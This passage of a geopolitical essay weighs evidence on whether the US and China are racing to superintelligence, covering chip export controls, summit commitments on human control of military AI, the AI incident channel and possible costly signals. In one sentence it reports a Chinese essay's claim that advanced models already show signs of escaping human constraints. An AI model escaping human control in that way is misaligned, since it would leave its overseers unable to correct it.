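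A security-seeking government might talk this way if it believed the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others. The word "dominance" fits a greedy government slightly better, since a state that wanted only safety could settle for not falling behind. But a frightened government may think no lead is large enough, and American voters like to hear that their country is winning. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks.

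American leaders' beliefs about the danger of superintelligence matter too. In the earlier example, a security-seeking state preferred mutual restraint when it thought racing alone had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the same payoffs, it would rather race alone if it put that chance below 4%. A government that doubts the danger may therefore race whether or not it is greedy. Trump was playing down calls for an AI slowdown in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that by the Shenzhen summit in November he was saying that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, so his view may be changing.

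In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress and cannot commit the government, so its recommendation deserves much less weight than a president's words. The comparison is also ambiguous. The United States started the original Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but it continued after learning that Germany had no bomb, and used the weapon against Japan. A Chinese reader could take the proposal as a sign of fear, or as a warning that a country may go on to use a weapon it built out of fear.

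### How American companies promoted the race story

Much of the American belief that China is racing comes from people with something to gain from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher cited by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They think some people who tell the story believe it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

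American companies have used Chinese competition to argue against many kinds of regulation. A photographer at Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony captured his notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still writing in favour of steps to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

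Companies have also used the same story to argue for opposite policies, and each company's argument suits its own business. Anthropic, which makes AI models, has argued that the United States must keep its best chips from China to stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that the United States will stay ahead by selling them to China, because Chinese developers will then keep building on American technology.

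Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force wanted more missiles and predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds that could reach America. Satellite images later showed that it had only a few.

AI companies may be right about the race despite their financial interest in it, and they know more about the technology than most officials do. But when ten executives with the same incentive describe the race to an official, their accounts are not independent evidence. For an observer in Beijing, the lobbying makes profit a possible explanation for American talk of winning, alongside fear and greed. That makes the talk slightly weaker evidence of what Washington wants, although the resulting policies still affect Beijing.

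### Chinese statements about control

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said their countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi may well have meant it, since the Communist Party dislikes anything it cannot control. But a greedy China would lose nothing by saying the same, and would gain if the United States, the leader in AI, slowed down.

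An essay in *Qiushi* that month warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Chinese officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so the essay was probably not meant only for foreigners. However, it was about global AI governance, over which China wants more influence, and one essay does not commit the government to anything.

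The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of what the party believes about the danger than of what it wants, but those beliefs could still affect how China behaves. In the earlier example, even a greedy state preferred mutual restraint to racing alone once it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 31%. If China's leaders are that worried, an agreement might hold even if they are not security-seeking. It would be a good sign if the warning led to legal limits on what Chinese companies may build.

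Other Chinese statements are more ambitious. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is weak evidence of greed, because many governments want to lead an important industry and the plan is mostly about economic growth.

Chinese companies also want to build very powerful AI. Alibaba plans to build superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is AGI. Company plans are weak evidence of a government's motives, but they may be slightly stronger evidence in China, where the government can stop a company more easily. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted a huge share sale by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing could probably stop Alibaba's superintelligence plan too if it objected. But allowing the plan doesn't show that Beijing shares the goal,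 since it may only want Alibaba to succeed commercially.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

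China's lack of secrecy is a useful clue that its government may not be seeking a decisive advantage from AI. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese companies, by contrast, still let anyone download many of their best AI models, which a government hoping for a decisive advantage would have good reason to stop. China's main AI policy since August 2025, "AI Plus", also concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030.

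There is evidence on the other side:

- **Company ambitions.** Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but only in a footnote.
- **China's position.** A country that is behind has reason to hide a race, because announcing one might make the leader speed up. Giving models away also wins users abroad, so a racing country might allow it until its models pulled ahead.
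- **Secret work.** A government project could use the same data centres as commercial ones, so outsiders might not notice it.

China is probably not in an all-out sprint, as Rendall and colleagues conclude, though that conclusion could soon be out of date. They warn that Beijing may feel forced to race if it comes to believe Washington is racing. They also argue that the United States has not raced consistently, because it repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. That argument weakened the next month, when Washington tightened the limits.

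### Chip controls and the licensed H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It said China would otherwise use them for weapons and mass surveillance. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, rather than aim, as before, to stay just a couple of generations ahead.

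A security-seeking United States would want to deny the Chinese army better computers, but could hardly do that without also slowing Chinese businesses. A greedy United States would want to hold back the whole Chinese economy. Sullivan's words fit greed somewhat better, but a government afraid of its rival gaining a decisive advantage might also want the largest lead it could get.

U.S. export controls on chips could make war over Taiwan more likely, whatever their purpose. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war would probably stop production. China has less to lose from a halt in production if the United States already keeps it from buying the best chips. In Copeland's terms, the controls reduce what China gains from continued trade.

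In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Letting a rival buy chips despite some military risk could reassure it. But the Trump administration had other reasons to allow the sales. The government would earn money from them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said of an earlier chip that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and a greedy state would also want its rival to depend on it.

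Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but that there had been a "paucity of orders". He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. As with stockpiles, China would make this effort whether it simply feared being cut off or expected to be cut off after attacking Taiwan, so the lack of orders is almost no evidence of its motive.

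China's small orders of H200 chips are better evidence about whether it is sprinting towards superintelligence, since a country that hoped to win within two or three years would presumably buy every good chip it could. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that China is sprinting. Suppose also that China would have a 25% chance of ordering few H200s if it were sprinting and a 60% chance if it were not. The observer's estimate should then fall to about 22%. But Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. If that raises the 25% chance to 40%, the estimate should fall only to about 31%.

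On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes another source of friction that week, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

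The scandal may explain why the rules came at a time that makes them look hostile, because officials had reason to appear tough on Nvidia. The rules' coverage of rented chips is better evidence of American intentions. A chip in a foreign data centre is less dangerous than one in China, since its owner can switch it off in a crisis. If the United States worried only about military use, it might therefore prefer renting chips to selling them. But a company can train a model on rented chips and take a copy home, and the owner of the chips may never learn what the model was for. So the new rules are only weak evidence that the United States wants to hold China back in general.

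### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published separate summaries rather than a joint document, but both included the commitment in nearly the same words. That makes it the best-documented understanding the two countries have about military AI.

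Neither government gave up much by agreeing. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, and no public evidence suggests that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles. But China had not made such a commitment before, and American officials had been urging it to since the spring. Its agreement is therefore slightly more informative than the American one.

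Nobody can verify the promise without examining the computers in the other side's command centres. The promise also covers only the final decision. AI could still judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation. Rendall and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on AI's judgment in a crisis.

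Automatic nuclear launch might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. If China broke its 2024 commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, it might do so because it feared an American first strike.

### The AI dialogue and incident channel

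American and Chinese diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. Fudan University (2026) credits Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. That September, officials from both countries discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held as part of those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

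A few days after the September talks, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their two announcements side by side. They are almost identical, with two differences:

- **The name.** The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI. China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".
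- **The next exchange.** The White House said it would happen "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026".

The first difference is over what to call the technology, and it is more than a matter of translation. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese announcement kept the old term. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that an American report of what Xi accepted may not match what Beijing is willing to put in writing.

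The announcements leave out most of the details the channel needs to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In talks before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. A government could therefore keep quiet about an accident and claim that it had broken no promise.

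The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. China called them an "important pathway" (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". A greedy state that led in AI would reject international limits on its technology, but so would a security-seeking one that thought its rival would cheat. China can more easily favour limits that would mostly bind the United States, the current leader.

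As of early December, there appears to be no public report of the November exchange. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China mentions the need for more communication about AI safety but not a session of the dialogue. If the exchange was postponed, a delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence about either side. A long silence would be more worrying, because simply holding a meeting reveals no secrets.

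Neither government gave anything up by agreeing to talk. The channel could still prevent an unwanted conflict, as could the military crisis communications they are also negotiating.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent announced the most ambitious of these commitments on television the day after the Shenzhen summit. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

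The first of these promises would cover almost every weapon that uses AI. It might even rule out guns such as the Phalanx, which American warships carry and which can shoot down an incoming missile without a person's approval. Chinese warships have similar guns. If this broad version is right, both countries would have to change weapons they already use. The last promise covers only the start of a major operation, which no government is known to leave to a machine, so neither country gave up anything if that version is right.

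The Chinese account doesn't settle which version Xi accepted, because it reports his remark about human control of AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day doesn't settle it either. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the declaration's main points as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote nine days after the summit that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

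Xi may have agreed privately to what Bessent described, and private commitments can be sincere. But the September dispute over terminology is a reason to be cautious about American summaries of Chinese views. Beijing may also want to avoid committing itself on military AI, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise.

Compliance would be hard to verify even with a signed agreement. An inspector might see a person at a control panel but could not tell whether that person had time to think or simply approved every target the computer suggested. A software update could remove the human step overnight. Because inspectors would have so little chance of catching a violation, a clean record would hardly change an observer's estimate of either country's motives.

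### What would separate the readings better

The likelihood ratios in this table are rough judgments, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others. As before, a ratio above 1 means the evidence favours greed.

| Evidence | Security-seeking reading | Greedy reading | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Trump on winning and dominance | Fears what China would do with a lead | Wants to impose its will on others | 1.1 |
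| Commission's Manhattan Project proposal | Fears that China will reach AGI first | Wants AGI for power | 1.0 |
| Chip controls since 2022 | Slows China's armed forces | Holds back China's whole economy | 1.1 |
| H200 licences | Accepts some risk to keep trade going | Earns money and keeps China dependent | 0.95 |
| Chip rules of November 2026 | Closes a loophole | Denies China even chips it doesn't possess | 1.1 |
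| 2024 nuclear statement | Fears an accidental war | Fears the same, and had already made the promise | 1.0 |
| **China** | | | |
| Xi on human control | Fears losing control of AI | Wants the leader to slow down | 0.95 |
| *Qiushi* essay | Warns its own officials of a danger | Seeks influence over global rules | 0.95 |
| 2017 plan to lead in AI | Wants growth and self-reliance | Wants to overtake and dominate | 1.05 |
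| Companies' superintelligence plans | Companies want profit | The state will use the results | 1.0 |
| Few H200 orders | Avoids relying on a rival | Prepares for a war and an embargo | 1.0 |
| 2024 nuclear statement | Fears an accidental war | Fears the same, at little cost | 0.95 |
| **Both countries** | | | |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Wants to prevent accidents | Wants the same | 1.0 |
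| Shenzhen understanding | Wants humans to stay in charge | Makes a promise nobody can check | 1.0 |

If all these items were independent, an observer who began by giving each country a 40% chance of being greedy would end at about 46% for the United States and 37.5% for China. The real changes should be smaller, because several items on each side reflect the same policy. The small gap between the two countries also partly reflects their different positions, since the United States has advanced chips to withhold and China does not. This evidence does not justify a confident judgment about either country.

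Better evidence would have to come from acts that a greedy state would find hard to imitate. Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing research on AI safety would signal cooperative intentions, as when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But they also argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. A greedy state would therefore have nearly as much reason to share as a security-seeking one, so sharing would be useful but would reveal little about motive.

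These observations would reveal more about either country:

- **It accepts inspection of its largest computing sites.** Suppose 10% of greedy states and 35% of security-seeking ones would accept. Acceptance would lower a 40% estimate of greed to 16%, while refusal would raise it only to 48%, because even a security-seeking state has secrets to protect.
- **It accounts for nearly all its advanced chips.** A state with a secret military project would have to give it up or risk a visible gap in the records.
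- **It stops one of its own leading companies from training a dangerous model while the rival's companies continue.** This would cost it part of its lead, or put it further behind.
- **It trades access for monitoring.** The United States could offer better chips for civilian use if China let inspectors check how it used them. An American offer would suggest that Washington mainly fears military use, and Chinese acceptance would suggest that Beijing has less to hide.
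- **It signs a single text on military AI that names the weapons covered.** A list that included weapons already in service would require both sides to give something up.
- **It reports an embarrassing AI accident before the rival finds out.** This would reveal a weakness, which a state planning to exploit AI against its rival would prefer to hide.
- **It keeps the AI dialogue going through a crisis over Taiwan.** Both governments have used talks as leverage, so continuing them would mean giving up a way to apply pressure.
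- **Its leading researchers stop publishing and its companies stop releasing models.** This would be a warning that a secret race had begun, though fear could be the reason for it.
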